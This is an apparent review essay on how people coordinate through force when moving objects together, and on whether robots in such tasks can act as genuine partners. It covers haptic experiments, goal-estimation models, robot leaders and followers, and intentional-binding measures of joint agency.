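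Students working alone took 680 milliseconds on average. Pairs were 54.5 milliseconds faster than the average of their two members (an effect size of *d* = 0.81) and 24.8 milliseconds faster than their quicker member (*d* = 0.39). Only 2 of the 30 students did better alone than with their partner. Yet people used 2.1 times as much force in pairs as alone, and most of the extra force opposed their partner. Some said their partner had got in the way.

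*Perspectives on human-human sensorimotor interactions for the design of rehabilitation robots* (Sawers and Ting, 2014) describes it as well established that people try harder when someone else is around. That effect doesn't explain the result well, because the other student was also behind the curtain during the solo trials. Reed and colleagues favoured a different explanation. In many pairs, one person did more of the accelerating and the other more of the braking, a division of work that isn't possible alone. Since partners could communicate only through the crank, the researchers concluded that they must have used it to develop a cooperative strategy.

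Takagi, Beckers and Burdet dispute this in *Motion Plan Changes Predictably in Dyadic Reaching* (2016). They linked the wrists of eight pairs almost rigidly and had them reach for a target together after a countdown. Some pairs again seemed to divide the work into accelerating and braking. But the person who accelerated was also the one who reached faster alone, and in seven of the eight pairs the pattern of forces showed no consistent change over 30 reaches. A simulation of two people who each planned their own movement and ignored the other's plan produced much the same forces.

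In another part of the experiment, the partners had to push against each other before they started moving. They kept pushing until they reached the target, and continued to do this over 30 attempts, although it achieved nothing. Reed's students had also pushed against each other while waiting for the next target. An apparent division of labour can therefore arise without any agreement between the partners. It might still make them faster, but it is poor evidence of a cooperative strategy.

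Opposing forces may nevertheless be useful. Van der Wel, Knoblich and Sebanz asked people to swing an upside-down pendulum between two targets by pulling on cords attached to its base. Thorne, Honisch and colleagues (2019) report in *Temporal Structure in Haptic Signaling Under a Cooperative Task* that pulls overlapped more in pairs than in individuals, and that this overlap may have given the pairs a channel for coordinating. This is plausible because someone holding a slack cord can't feel what is happening at the other end.

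Thorne and colleagues looked for signals in such forces. They had 15 pairs of people hold a rod between their index fingers and steer it to collect coins on a screen, but had to exclude one pair. They recorded who was pressing in each quarter of a second and treated every two consecutive readings as a possible signal, which gave 16 kinds. Pairs used more than half of these, while people doing the task alone with both hands used only a quarter. But two people are bound to be less synchronised than one person's two hands, and that alone would produce more combinations. To show that the forces were signals, one would also need to show that partners responded to them.

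### When partners want different things

If force lets people communicate their plans, it should help most when the plans conflict. In *Haptic Human-Robot Collaboration*, Groten (2011) tested this by having pairs steer a single virtual object along a path that scrolled down their screens. Both partners could feel the object's weight through their handles. In one condition they also felt the force their partner applied, and in the other they could only see its effect on the object.

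In the first experiment, 12 pairs followed the same path. On a scale where 1 meant no error and 0 the worst trial in the experiment, they scored 0.44 when they felt each other's force and 0.38 when they didn't. This difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment with only 12 pairs could easily have missed a modest benefit. The average force with which partners opposed each other rose from 0.13 to 1.66 newtons, with large differences between pairs.

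In the second experiment, 29 pairs came to forks in the path. Each partner saw their own version of the fork, in which one branch could be thicker than the other and so easier to follow. At some forks the same branch was thicker for both partners, at some only one partner had a preference, and at others they preferred opposite branches. The partners had seen both screens beforehand, so they knew they might disagree.

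This time, feeling the partner's force clearly improved performance. It accounted for about a third of the variation in performance that other factors left unexplained (partial η² = 0.33). Performance stayed fairly stable as the partners' preferences diverged if they could feel each other's force, but got worse if they could not. People also worked harder when they could feel their partner's force, so they achieved no more for a given amount of effort.

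Groten concludes that people negotiate their intentions through touch. Partners who prefer different branches must end up with plans that mesh, much as Bratman requires. But the force a person feels also moves their hand. If one person pulled harder and dragged the other down the left branch, the pair would also avoid getting stuck in the middle, but that would hardly be negotiation. The results show that a physical link helps pairs settle on one route, but not whether they do so by understanding each other.

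### Partners who didn't know they had one

In *Two is better than one*, Ganesh, Takagi and colleagues (2014) did not tell people about the link. Ten pairs followed a moving target in 60 one-minute trials, and in half of these an elastic band joined their hands. The partners could see each other, but not each other's hands or screens. They felt forces on the handle, and a questionnaire afterwards confirmed that they did not know where these came from.

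People tracked the target better when linked to a more skilful partner, and the more skilful the partner, the more they improved (a correlation of 0.79). More surprisingly, they also did better when linked to a partner who was *worse* than they were. The researchers then varied what was at the other end of the band, using new participants:

- When the handle replayed forces recorded from an earlier pair, everyone did worse than alone.
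- When the band joined people to the recorded movements of someone who had done the task alone, they improved if that person had been better than they were, though less than with a live partner. If that person had been worse, so did they.
- When the band joined them directly to the target, they improved, but less than with another beginner.
- When the partner was an expert, whose average error was 1.3 cm against 5.1 cm for beginners, they improved less than one would expect from a beginner with the same advantage over them.

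The first two results rule out some simple explanations, such as that any force makes people pay more attention or stiffen their arms. The other two are hard to explain if the band only pulls people towards the right place, because a band attached to the target itself would do that best. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that people implicitly expect the force on their hand to behave like a partner similar to themselves, and benefit less when it doesn't.

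### Estimating the partner's target

Takagi, Ganesh and colleagues (2017), in *Physically interacting individuals estimate the partner's goal to enhance their movements*, propose a mechanism that could explain how both partners gain. In their "interpersonal goal integration" model, each person uses the force to work out where the partner thinks the target is, and combines this with what they can see themselves. Suppose you are one of the partners:

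1. You know where your own hand is and feel a pull of 2.4 newtons to the right. With a band of 120 newtons per metre, your partner's hand must be 2 cm to the right of yours.
2. You assume that your partner is doing roughly what you are doing, which is driving a hand towards a target. People differ in how strongly they correct their errors, so you estimate this by comparing your partner's movements with the target you can see. Say that your partner pushes with 3 newtons for each centimetre of error.
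3. You work backwards from your partner's movement. If your partner is pushing to the right with 6 newtons, they must take the target to be 2 cm to the right of their hand, and so 4 cm to the right of yours.
4. You average this position with your own visual estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable, and move towards the result.

(The full model also includes speeds, accelerations and delays in the senses. Nobody does these sums consciously, and Takagi and colleagues leave open how the nervous system might do them.)

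The last step explains why a worse partner can help. Statisticians measure the unreliability of an estimate by its variance, the average of its squared errors if it has no consistent bias. The best way to combine two such estimates is to weight each by 1 divided by its variance. Suppose the worse partner's estimates have a variance of 4 and the better partner's a variance of 1. The weights are then 1/4 and 1, which means that the worse estimate counts for a fifth of the average and the better one for four-fifths. If the worse partner puts the target at 10 cm and the better partner puts it at 12 cm, the combined estimate is 11.6 cm. Its variance is

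1 / (1/4 + 1/1) = 0.8.

A variance of 0.8 is lower than either partner's own, which is 4 for the worse partner and 1 for the better one. Typical error, the square root of the variance, falls by about 55% for the worse partner and about 11% for the better one.

This calculation holds only if the partners' errors are independent. If they always made the same mistakes, averaging their estimates would not reduce the error. The calculation also covers only a single exchange, because once each person's movements reflect the other's estimate, the two estimates are no longer independent.

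Takagi and colleagues compared their model with three others, using data from nine pairs who each did ten one-minute trials and were linked in half of them. Both the better and the worse partners improved when linked.

| Model | What each person follows | Prediction for the better partner | Prediction for the worse partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No computation | The target they see, while the band pulls on their hand | No improvement | Improves |
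| Follow the better | The partner's hand when it is nearer the target, and otherwise the target | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| Multi-sensory integration | A weighted average of the target and the partner's *hand* | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| Interpersonal goal integration | A weighted average of the target and the partner's *estimate of the target* | Improves | Improves |

The last two models differ only in whether people use where the partner's hand is or where the partner wants it to be. The multi-sensory model probably fails because a hand following an unpredictable target usually lags behind it, so steering towards the partner's hand means copying that delay.

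The model may also explain why recordings did not help the way live partners did. A real partner gives way a little when pulled, and in the model, people allow for this when they interpret their partner's movements. A recording never gives way, so anyone who interprets it as a partner will misread it.

Takagi and colleagues' model beat three rivals, but it could still be wrong. *Human-machine-human interaction in motor control and rehabilitation*, a review, mentions other reasons why a worse partner might help. For example, the link may smooth out erratic movements, or partners may fall into different roles. Takagi and colleagues also built their model into a robot partner, which is a further argument in its favour. A later paper, *Individuals physically interacting in a group rapidly coordinate their movement*, extends the idea from pairs to groups.

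### Hard tables and soft mattresses

When two people move a mattress together, it transmits force much less faithfully than a table would. *Haptic communication between humans is tuned by the hard or soft mechanics of interaction* (Takagi, Usai and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which a hard, medium or soft virtual spring linked the wrists of 14 pairs of people. The hard spring was about ten times as stiff as the medium one and nearly sixty times as stiff as the soft one. The target was a cloud of ten dots, so its exact position was uncertain.

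The worse partners improved more with the hard spring than with the other two. The better partners improved by about the same amount with all three, but with the hard and medium springs their muscles worked harder than when they were alone. It looks as if the better partner led and the worse one followed, as the researchers had expected for hard couplings. But when they simulated people who followed whichever partner was closer to the target, both partners did worse than alone and used far too much effort.

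The 2017 model didn't fit either, because it predicted the same improvement with every spring. The researchers suspected that a softer spring makes the partner's target harder to sense. To check this, they had eight people follow an invisible target that they could feel through the spring. The participants' errors grew as the spring got softer. When the researchers added this uncertainty to the model, its predictions closely matched the data.

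The earlier arithmetic shows why a soft spring mainly affects the worse partner. Suppose the spring adds 4 to the variance of anything a person learns through it. The better partner then combines their own variance of 1 with a variance of 8, which gives 0.89 instead of 0.8. The worse partner combines 4 with 5, which gives 2.2 instead of 0.8. The better partner loses little because they weren't relying much on the other person.

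In the model, the better partner makes an extra effort because both people are trying to follow the target as well as possible, not because either is trying to help. Someone who sees a strong partner work harder while a weak one improves would naturally call this assistance, but might be wrong.

Other experiments suggest that the better partner's gain has limits. In *On the Role of Physical Interaction on Performance of Object Manipulation* (Mojtahedi, Fu and Santello, 2017), people balanced an object either alone with both hands or with a partner, and only those who were worse alone benefited from the partner. Beckers, van Asseldonk and van der Kooij estimated in *Haptic human–human interaction does not improve individual visuomotor adaptation* (2020) that, at the usual connection stiffness of 120 newtons per metre, a partner became a hindrance when their error was more than about 30% larger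 than one's own. Ideal averaging can't explain this, because even a very unreliable estimate does no harm if it gets a small enough weight. Either people give bad partners too much weight, or they can't entirely resist the pull on their hand.

### Does practising together help later?

Ganesh and colleagues also reported that linked practice made people better at the task when they were alone again. In the middle 40 trials, they rotated the cursor's movements by 80 degrees, so pushing the hand forwards moved the cursor almost sideways. People who were linked in half of these trials did better in the remaining solo trials than people who had always practised alone. In 2017, Takagi and colleagues found something similar without the rotation when they compared their nine pairs with ten people who practised alone.

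Beckers and colleagues could not reproduce this result. They used the same rotation with four groups of 20 people. One group always practised alone, one was linked in about half of the trials, one was linked equally often by a band twice as stiff, and one was linked in every rotated trial except the last 12. All four groups improved by similar amounts (*p* = 0.36), and being linked didn't make people learn faster. People did track the target better while they were linked, as in the earlier studies.

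Beckers and colleagues give two reasons to believe their result. First, people adapt to a rotated cursor by noticing their errors, so a partner who reduces those errors leaves them less to learn from. Robots that guide people's movements usually have the same drawback. Second, Ganesh and colleagues measured improvement from the group's average starting error, while Beckers and colleagues used each person's own. If Beckers and colleagues had used the group average, the people who practised alone would have appeared to improve more than two of the linked groups.

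Other studies that Beckers and colleagues mention mostly support their findings. One used the same rotation in an easier task with few participants and found no significant benefit. Another had people learn to move against an unfamiliar force and also found no benefit. In an experiment by van der Wel and colleagues, pairs learned to balance a stick no faster than individuals. The immediate benefit of being linked is therefore much better established than any lasting one.

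### Fast and slow partners

In all the tracking experiments, the target set the pace, but people carrying a table have to set it themselves, and some people naturally move faster than others. In *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction*, Verdel, Berret and Burdet (2026) call this tendency vigour and study what happens when a fast person and a slow one move together. Ten pairs turned their wrists to reach targets at whatever speed they liked, first alone and then linked by a virtual elastic band. In some trials the device resisted their movements, as if they were pushing through something thick.

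The forces between partners were tiny. If each partner had kept to their own pace, they would have pulled against each other, and more so with a stiffer band. For the furthest target, the forces were about half of what independent movement would have produced with the softer band and about a tenth with the stiffer one. In the reaching experiment of 2016, by contrast, partners seemed to move independently. The experimenters had trained them to move within a set time, so they may have had less reason to adapt.

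Without the extra resistance, the pairs moved faster than either partner had alone. For the furthest target, the slower partners typically moved 30% faster than they had alone, and the faster partners 20% faster. With resistance, pairs moved at about the faster partner's usual speed. The slower partner's vigour mainly predicted how fast a pair moved compared with other pairs, while the faster partner's vigour predicted almost nothing, which suggests that the faster partner was not simply leading.

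Verdel and colleagues explain this with a model in which the pair's plan reflects the faster partner's impatience but also accounts for the slower partner's timing. The faster partner can't know exactly how long the slower one will take, only roughly how their movements vary, so the pair plans to limit fluctuations in the force between them. The uncertainty builds up during a movement, and shorter movements limit it, so both partners move faster than they would alone. Resistance steadies the link and makes speed more tiring, which leaves them little reason to hurry.

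This was the only model tested that reproduced the whole pattern of results. Its predictions of how long a movement would take were typically off by 29 milliseconds with the softer band and 51 with the stiffer one. A simpler model, in which the faster partner leads, was off by 35 and 38. It was more accurate with the stiffer band, but it can't explain why pairs moved faster than their faster member. Ten pairs is a small sample for testing a theory about differences between pairs. Everyone did the solo trials first, so some of the increase in speed may have come from practice, but practice is unlikely to explain all of it because the faster partners were no faster alone at the end than at the start.

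### Estimating a target and intending to act together

The people in the experiment by Ganesh and colleagues helped each other without knowing that they had a partner. They had no common knowledge and no intentions about each other's intentions, so they did not meet Bratman's conditions. They hadn't expressed the readiness to commit themselves that Gilbert requires. They didn't even meet Butterfill's minimal conditions, because neither person expected the outcome to result from both their actions. If the goal-integration model is right, people can estimate a partner's target, and benefit from the estimate, without sharing an intention or knowing that the partner exists.

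The "goal" in these experiments is also very limited. It is the place where a person thinks a dot is, whereas researchers who want machines to infer people's goals usually mean something more ambitious, such as learning what a person values. Both people are already trying to follow the dot for their own reasons, and each uses the other as a second source of evidence about where it is. Similarly, someone can look out of the window, work out from passers-by's umbrellas whether they believe it is raining, and use that to improve their own plans without going for a walk with them.

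The partners in Groten's second experiment come closer to sharing an intention. They knew about each other, had one object to move and had to settle on one route. The same was true of the 21 pairs in *Trends in Haptic Communication of Human-Human Dyads* (Jensen, Salmon and Killpack, 2021), who carried a wooden board over a metre long and weighing about 10 kg round corners and past obstacles. Only the leader in each pair was told where to go, and the follower had to help. In half of the trials, the follower wore a blindfold and neither could speak. The pairs could still do the tasks, although the board moved at different speeds and they twisted it with different amounts of force.

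These followers very probably intended to carry the board with the leader, but they had that intention because the experimenters had asked them to help before anyone touched the board. They then used the forces they felt through the board to work out how to help. None of these experiments tests whether people can form a shared intention through force alone, or whether they owe each other anything once they have started. To test for such an obligation, an experimenter would have to give one partner a good reason to let go.

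Force can also leave a partner's plan ambiguous. Jensen and colleagues describe work by Dumora and colleagues on what a follower can tell from the leader's force on a long object. The force felt much the same whether the leader wanted both people to step sideways or wanted to rotate the object around the follower. Two people carrying a table through a doorway face this choice, and a follower who can't see the doorway may have to ask which movement the leader wants.

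## Experiments in which a robot takes the partner's place

People can't say exactly how they interpret the forces they feel through a shared object. Experimenters can replace one partner with a robot programmed to interpret those forces in a particular way, and then see whether people do as well with the robot as they do with each other.

### A haptic Turing test

In Kyle Reed and Michael Peshkin's experiments with human pairs, one partner had seemed to do more of the accelerating and the other more of the braking. Reed, Patton and Peshkin (2007), in *Replicating Human-Human Physical Interaction*, programmed a robot to play one of these roles and expected the person to take up the other. The experiment resembled a Turing test, with force in place of written messages. People believed that they were working with another human, but they did not take up the complementary role.

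Reed and Peshkin followed this in 2008 with what they called a "haptic Turing test". According to the summary by Allen, Rogers and Short in *Haptic Communication in Human-Human and Human-Robot Co-Manipulation*, two people together were faster than one person alone, and faster than a person with the robot, whether or not that person knew it was a robot. People who took the robot for a human worked faster than people who knew it was a robot. So the robot passed as human but did not give people the speed advantage that a human partner gave them.

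Reed and colleagues concluded that people who move something together engage in a subtle negotiation, which the robot could not take part in. Takagi, Beckers and Burdet later argued that the apparent division of labour arises because each person reaches for the target at their own pace. If they are right, Reed's robot may also have copied the wrong thing, because it reproduced only the resulting forces and not the behaviour that produced them.

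Passing as a human partner may not have been very difficult. Woolford and Suzuki (2026) note in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency in embodied joint action* that people in physically linked tasks may struggle to tell a human partner from an artificial one, even when its program is simple and its movements are mechanical. Someone in a force experiment gets only a few seconds of pushing and pulling while busy with the target, unlike the judge in Turing's test, who can ask about anything and has no other task.

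### A robot that estimates the target

Takagi and colleagues gave their robot the goal-integration model instead of having it copy the forces people produce. The robot used the forces on the link to estimate where the person thought the moving target was, and combined this with its own estimate. Twelve people tracked the target in three sessions of ten trials, and the robot joined them in half of the trials. Its tracking error was 2 cm smaller than the average person's in one session, about the same in another and 3.5 cm larger in the remaining one.

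People tracked the target better with all three versions than alone, and they improved about as much as people had with human partners. The result with the bad robot is the most informative because an elastic band that pulls someone towards a better tracker's hand would help them even if nobody estimated anything, but a pull towards a worse tracker's hand can hardly do so. Recordings of people who tracked badly had made their partners track worse.

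This result is hard to reconcile with the later estimate by Beckers and colleagues that a partner becomes a hindrance once their error is about 30% larger than one's own. The bad robot's error was almost 70% larger than the beginners' average of 5.1 cm in the earlier experiment. The two teams may have measured skill differently, or the robot's mistakes may have been easier to discount than a person's.

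People who had practised with the robot also tracked the target better on their own afterwards than people who had always practised alone, and about as well as those who had practised with a human. But Beckers and colleagues could not reproduce the lasting benefit of practising with a human, so there is reason to doubt that any benefit from practising with the robot would last either.

The robot and the person were following the same dot, so the robot never had to choose between its own target and the person's. Partners who want to carry a table to different rooms have a harder problem, because averaging their goals would take the table into the wall between the two doors.

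### Leading and giving way

*Robots Taking Initiative in Collaborative Object Manipulation* (Rysbek, Oh and colleagues, 2023) begins with a study of how people settle such disagreements. Sixteen people, in changing pairs, carried a wooden tray to one of three places about 2.4 metres away without talking, gesturing or making eye contact. Each had private instructions. Those with a "hard" goal had to get the tray to a particular place even if their partner disagreed, those with a "soft" goal preferred one place but could give it up, and those with no goal had to follow. The researchers left out conflicts between two hard goals because neither partner could give way.

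Hard and soft goals are described as different levels of "commitment", but the word here means only how firmly someone pursues a goal. Having a hard goal does not give a person any obligation to the partner, and the person is prepared to override what the partner wants. This firmness is a feature of intention, because an intention resists reconsideration.

Force alone is a poor guide to which way someone wants to go, because gripping and walking also produce forces. The researchers therefore multiplied the force each person applied by the velocity of that person's handle in the same direction, which gives the power the person contributes. If the tray is moving left at 0.5 metres per second, someone who pushes it left with 4 newtons contributes 2 watts, and someone who pulls back with 4 newtons contributes minus 2 watts, which indicates opposition. Pairs who had agreed on the destination beforehand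 settled on a direction fastest, and conflicts between two soft goals were among the slowest to resolve.

Rysbek, Li and colleagues, in *Proactive Robot Control for Collaborative Manipulation Using Human Intent*, built a robot arm that can play any of these parts. It works roughly as follows:

1. From the force and movement of the tray, a classifier continually estimates which of the three places the person is heading for.
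2. If the robot has no goal of its own, it waits until the estimates have favoured one place for long enough, then helps to move the tray there.
3. If it has a hard goal, it pushes towards that place, harder while the person seems to be heading elsewhere and more gently once they seem to agree. If the opposing forces become excessive, it slows down and stops for safety.
4. If it has a soft goal, it does the same until the opposing forces pass a lower threshold, and then switches to the place the person seems to want. If the conflict goes on for too long after that, it becomes a follower and estimates the person's goal afresh.

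Ten people did 24 trials each with the robot. Neither partner had information about the other's goal except through the tray.

| Robot's goal | Trials | Tray went where it should | Safety stops | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Hard | 90 | 78 | 8 | 4 |
| Soft | 130 | 117 | 5 | 8 |

At least five of the failures happened because the person mixed up the places. The classifier coped surprisingly well with a robot that pushed back, given that it had learned from only 12 trials, in which two people moved the tray while the robot passively followed. When both partners had soft goals, the tray ended up at the robot's place in 34 of 60 trials, close to an even split. Participants rated the robot's behaviour 5.2 out of 7 for similarity to a human's, but nobody rated a human partner for comparison.

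A robot's hard goal works a little like an intention, since it determines where the robot pushes and persists when the partner resists. But it guides almost no further planning. If a chair blocked the way, the robot could not work out that someone should move it. Nor does the hard goal make the partner's intention part of the plan, as Bratman requires. The robot pushes harder until the person gives in, which is a milder form of the coercion in Bratman's example of taking someone to New York in the boot of a car. People with hard goals may do much the same, so the instructions made a shared intention unlikely even between humans.

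The soft goal comes closer to Bratman's idea. The robot gives up its own destination when agreement requires it, so if its plan meshes with the person's, this is not just luck. But the robot still does not intend that the two of them move the tray together, because its program does not distinguish a person who cooperates from one who merely stops resisting.

### Asking people what they want

A robot would have less to infer if people could tell it where they wanted to go. Domínguez-Vidal, Rodríguez and Sanfeliu (2024), in *Perception–Intention–Action Cycle in Human–Robot Collaborative Tasks*, tested this with 58 volunteers, including some who only provided training data. Each person helped a wheeled robot carry an 80 cm steel bar past walls and other obstacles. The robot planned its own route and added the person's push to the other influences on its movement.

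In one trial, the person came across a no-entry sign that the robot could not interpret, and had to push the robot back until it chose another route. The next trial was the same, except that the handle had buttons for taking control and for marking a path as blocked. The average force people applied fell from 8.6 to 5.7 newtons. They also rated their trust in the robot higher in the trials with buttons, at 5.0 out of 7 instead of 4.0. All 27 people in this part of the study did the trial without buttons first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. One of them complained that the robot should have been able to detect the sign, because a human would.

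The researchers then compared the buttons with a more sophisticated way to infer what people wanted. They trained a neural network to predict the force a person would apply during the next second, based on the previous two seconds, and reported an accuracy of over 92%. Eighteen new volunteers carried the bar using the predictor alone, the buttons alone (for going left, right or through the middle), and both together.

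The volunteers pushed less hard with the buttons than with the predictor (5.2 newtons against 8.0) and found the buttons safer and easier, but they thought the interaction was smoother with the predictor. The researchers had expected most people to prefer stating their intentions, but the volunteers split almost evenly over which system suited the task better. They rated the combination highest on nearly everything, and only with the combination did they tend to agree that the robot contributed as much as they did. However, they always used the combination last, when they had the most practice.

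Pressing a button marked "left" also makes the person's plan explicit, whereas a push might be a stumble. Gilbert's joint commitments depend on this kind of openness, but they require both partners to express their readiness, and the robot had no button to press.

### Robots as leaders and as followers

Allen and colleagues compared human and robot partners. Seventeen pairs of people moved a small board through a series of six movements that only the leader knew. Followers wore blindfolds, and nobody spoke except to coordinate with the researcher. Each person also did the task with a humanoid robot on wheels, keeping the same role. The robot wore a blindfold when following, to encourage people to think of it more as they did the human follower.

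| Who gave the rating | Human partner | Robot partner |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Followers | 3.7 | 3.3 |

Replacing the follower with a robot changed the average rating of how fluent the collaboration was, out of 5, much more than replacing the leader did. Yet the robot leader was less responsive than the robot follower, because it only moved along a path the researchers had planned in advance. The blindfolded human follower did all the adjusting and still found the collaboration nearly as fluent as with a human leader.

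The robot follower responded to its partner, but its controller ignored forces below 2 newtons to reduce noise. When some leaders pushed and felt no response, they pushed harder, overshot and had to correct, so the board swung back and forth. A better controller might have received a much better rating.

The researchers also looked for small accelerations that a follower might use to predict a change of direction. They could not reliably distinguish these from noise, perhaps because their sensor took at most five readings a second. How long a task took was unrelated to how fluent people thought it was, which is a reason not to measure how well partners work together by speed alone.

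### What force cannot tell a robot

According to *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025), a review of research on humanoid robots, force is still the clearest evidence a robot has of what its partner is about to do. But a robot that relies on force alone can only react to effort the person has already made, so it may respond sluggishly or make the person work harder than necessary. It also has difficulty distinguishing the person's intentions from disturbances in the environment. If a table leg catches on a carpet, the robot may detect much the same backward pull as when its partner wants to stop. If a robot with a hard goal mistook that pull for its partner's objection, it would push harder and might break the table leg.

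Tracking how forces change over time can remove some of this ambiguity. Mielke, Townsend and colleagues found in *Human-robot co-manipulation of extended objects* (2020) that leaders who wanted to slide a long board sideways began with a different sequence of twisting forces from those who wanted to turn it. A robot might therefore tell the two movements apart by how they begin, even when any single force reading could fit either.

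Cardona and colleagues also discuss signals that come before any force, such as where people look and which muscles they tense. These give a robot more time to respond, but eye trackers and muscle sensors can be intrusive and need calibrating. The review recommends combining several kinds of sensor.

Even a robot that knew exactly where its partner was about to move might not know why. Someone who slows down while carrying a table may be tired, may have changed their mind or may have noticed that the table won't fit through the door. The robot could help a tired partner by taking more of the weight, or help get the table through the door by tilting its end.

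### Measuring the sense of joint agency

People might work well with a robot without feeling that they were doing anything together. Researchers can ask them, but their answers may depend on how they think they ought to feel about robots. Many researchers therefore use an indirect measure called intentional binding, in which an action and its effect seem closer together in time if the action is intentional.

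Suppose a tone sounds half a second after a button is pressed. You might estimate the delay at 450 milliseconds if you pressed the button deliberately, but at 500 if a machine pushed your finger down. Psychologists have taken this difference, called binding, as a sign that you experience the tone as something you did, whether or not you think about it. Woolford and Suzuki describe an early experiment with pairs in which leaders and followers showed similar binding, although the followers felt less responsible for the tone. The experimenters inferred that the partners shared a sense of agency.

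Grynszpan and colleagues applied this measure to a robot in 2019. Two people moved linked handles and felt each other's forces, but the experimenters sometimes secretly replaced one of them with a robot. Woolford and Suzuki report that people consciously took the robot for a human, yet binding was stronger when the partner really was human. That suggests the difference affected people's sense of agency even though they hadn't noticed it. However, they also judged their own contribution to be larger with the robot, which is understandable because it gave way if they pushed hard enough. The two measures of agency therefore gave opposite results.

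A robot's appearance may matter too. Sahaï, Caspar and colleagues (2023), in *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, had 28 people do a reaction-time task with another human, a humanoid robot or a servomotor, which is a bare motor with no human features. Judging by their estimates of delays, people's sense of agency over both their own and their partner's actions was much weaker with the servomotor than with a human. It was stronger with the humanoid than with the servomotor. (Woolford and Suzuki cite this study as evidence that human-like features do not significantly change binding, which is hard to square with its abstract.)

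*When performing actions with robots, attribution of intentionality affects the sense of joint agency* (Navare, Ciardo and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that varied how people saw the same robot, a child-sized humanoid called iCub. According to *What is key to working harmoniously with robots?*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service, the partners moved a cursor to a target on a screen and confirmed its position, which set off a tone. In one experiment, iCub behaved mechanically. In the other, people first talked with it, exchanged glances and watched videos together, during which it showed human-like emotional reactions. Only the people in the second experiment had a sense of joint agency with the robot.

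The conversation and the videos, which were unrelated to moving a cursor, changed what people thought of iCub without giving it any new intention to act with them. The people who had talked to the robot had also spent more time with it, so familiarity may explain some of the difference.

Working with a robot can make it seem more like an agent. *Task sharing with the humanoid robot iCub* (Navare, Kompatsiari and colleagues, 2022) found that people were more likely to see iCub as intentional after sharing a task with it. *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) found that people feel less control over the results of their own actions when they interact with a robot, as they do with another person but not with a mechanical device. A robot that seems like a partner might therefore make people feel less responsible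 for what happens.

A follow-up to the iCub study suggests that movement may matter more than what people believe about the robot. In *Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues in the sense of joint agency*, Navare, Hobbelink and colleagues (2026) had a hidden human control the robot, so that it moved exactly as a person would. The experimenters told participants about the human controller in one session and said the robot was pre-programmed in another. In both sessions, and when participants worked with another human, their estimates of delays and their brain responses did not differ between their own actions and their partner's. The researchers took this as evidence of a sense of joint agency. However, an exploratory analysis suggested that people may disengage from the task sooner with the robot.

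Finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists, because a study can miss a real difference. And a robot that a person controls doesn't really take the partner's place. Participants were acting with another human through a machine, as two people do on the telephone.

### Does binding measure intention or predictability?

All these studies assume that binding is related to intention. Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, challenged this with a virtual-reality experiment. Some participants pressed a button, while others passively watched a virtual copy of their own arm doing it. Binding was just as strong in those who only watched, as long as what they saw matched what they felt. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, compared voluntary movements, passive movements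 and outside events that were about equally predictable, and found no evidence that binding depends on intention.

Woolford and Suzuki extended the challenge to joint action. They recruited 46 students in 23 pairs and gave each student a motorised arm that controlled a cursor. The students moved the cursor to one of two virtual buttons and pressed it, then estimated the delay before a tone. They did this alone, with the other student or with a computer. When two partners shared the cursor, its position was the average of theirs, and each felt a pull if they moved apart. The computer chose a button at random and moved straight to it, slightly faster than most people would, dragging the student along.

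The table shows the average estimates, in milliseconds, for each actual delay. The last column shows how strongly students agreed, from −3 to +3, that they had felt they were pressing the button intentionally.

| Condition | 300 ms | 500 ms | 700 ms | Felt intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 314 | 489 | 682 | 2.57 |
| With the computer | 341 | 491 | 632 | −2.24 |
| With another student | 387 | 507 | 661 | 0.24 |

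If binding measured the sense of agency, the delays should have seemed longest with the computer. Students' average estimates across the three delays were 495 milliseconds alone, 488 with the computer and 518 with another student, and the differences were not statistically significant. Sharing control mainly made students less accurate, so their estimates moved towards the middle of the range.

Woolford and Suzuki propose that binding depends on how well people can predict the moment of the press. The computer took away nearly all the students' control, but it moved so regularly that they always knew when the press was coming. In the 2019 experiment, the robot sometimes led and sometimes gave way, which may have made its timing harder to predict. That would explain the weaker binding with the robot, without assuming that people had sensed the absence of a human.

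Before each later block of the study, students did a few trials alone and learned the true delays, which kept their solo estimates accurate. The experiment could therefore detect differences between conditions, but not whether any binding had occurred. The students also knew who or what their partner was, which may have changed how they approached the task.

Only the computer condition separates predictability from the older view, and its results favour predictability. The press was predictable in that condition, but the students felt that they had hardly caused it. Among students paired with another student, those who felt that they had pressed the button intentionally gave shorter estimates, relative to their own solo estimates, than those who did not. So did those who tended to lead. This could support the older view, but predictability would also explain it, because leaders can predict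 the press better than followers can.

The 2024 iCub experiments are harder to explain by predictability if the robot moved in the same way during both. But people may have predicted the robot better when they saw it as an agent. Navare and colleagues suggest something similar, since their brain recordings indicated that people who saw iCub as intentional predicted the effects of its actions about as accurately as the effects of their own. If so, binding could depend on what people believe about a partner and still measure prediction. It would then be a useful measure of how well someone can anticipate a robot, but poor evidence that they feel they are acting with it, and even weaker evidence that they actually are.

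### Passing as a partner and being one

Some of these robots meet the test for coordination proposed at the start, since their movements change when the person's do. But people's impressions are unreliable evidence even of coordination. The robot leader in the experiment by Allen and colleagues did not adjust to its followers at all, and the followers still rated it nearly as highly as a human.

A person's feeling of acting with a partner is even weaker evidence of the partner's intentions. In the follow-up with the hidden operator, people responded in much the same way whether or not the experimenters told them the truth about who was moving the robot. On Searle's view, the people in these experiments could have we-intentions whatever their partner was. On Bratman's view, it matters whether the robot's plan takes the person's plan into account, which depends on the program. The soft goal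 in the tray experiment is better evidence of that than any rating, because we can read the rule that makes the robot give way.

Failing to pass as human also proves little about whether a robot can share an intention. Someone who operates a crane to help a friend lower a piano may share an intention with the friend, even though the crane moves nothing like a human arm.

A robot that feels like a partner may also lead people to rely on it more than they should. A conversation and some videos were apparently enough to give people a sense of joint agency with iCub, but they would not make the robot more reliable in a shared task such as carrying a table on the stairs.

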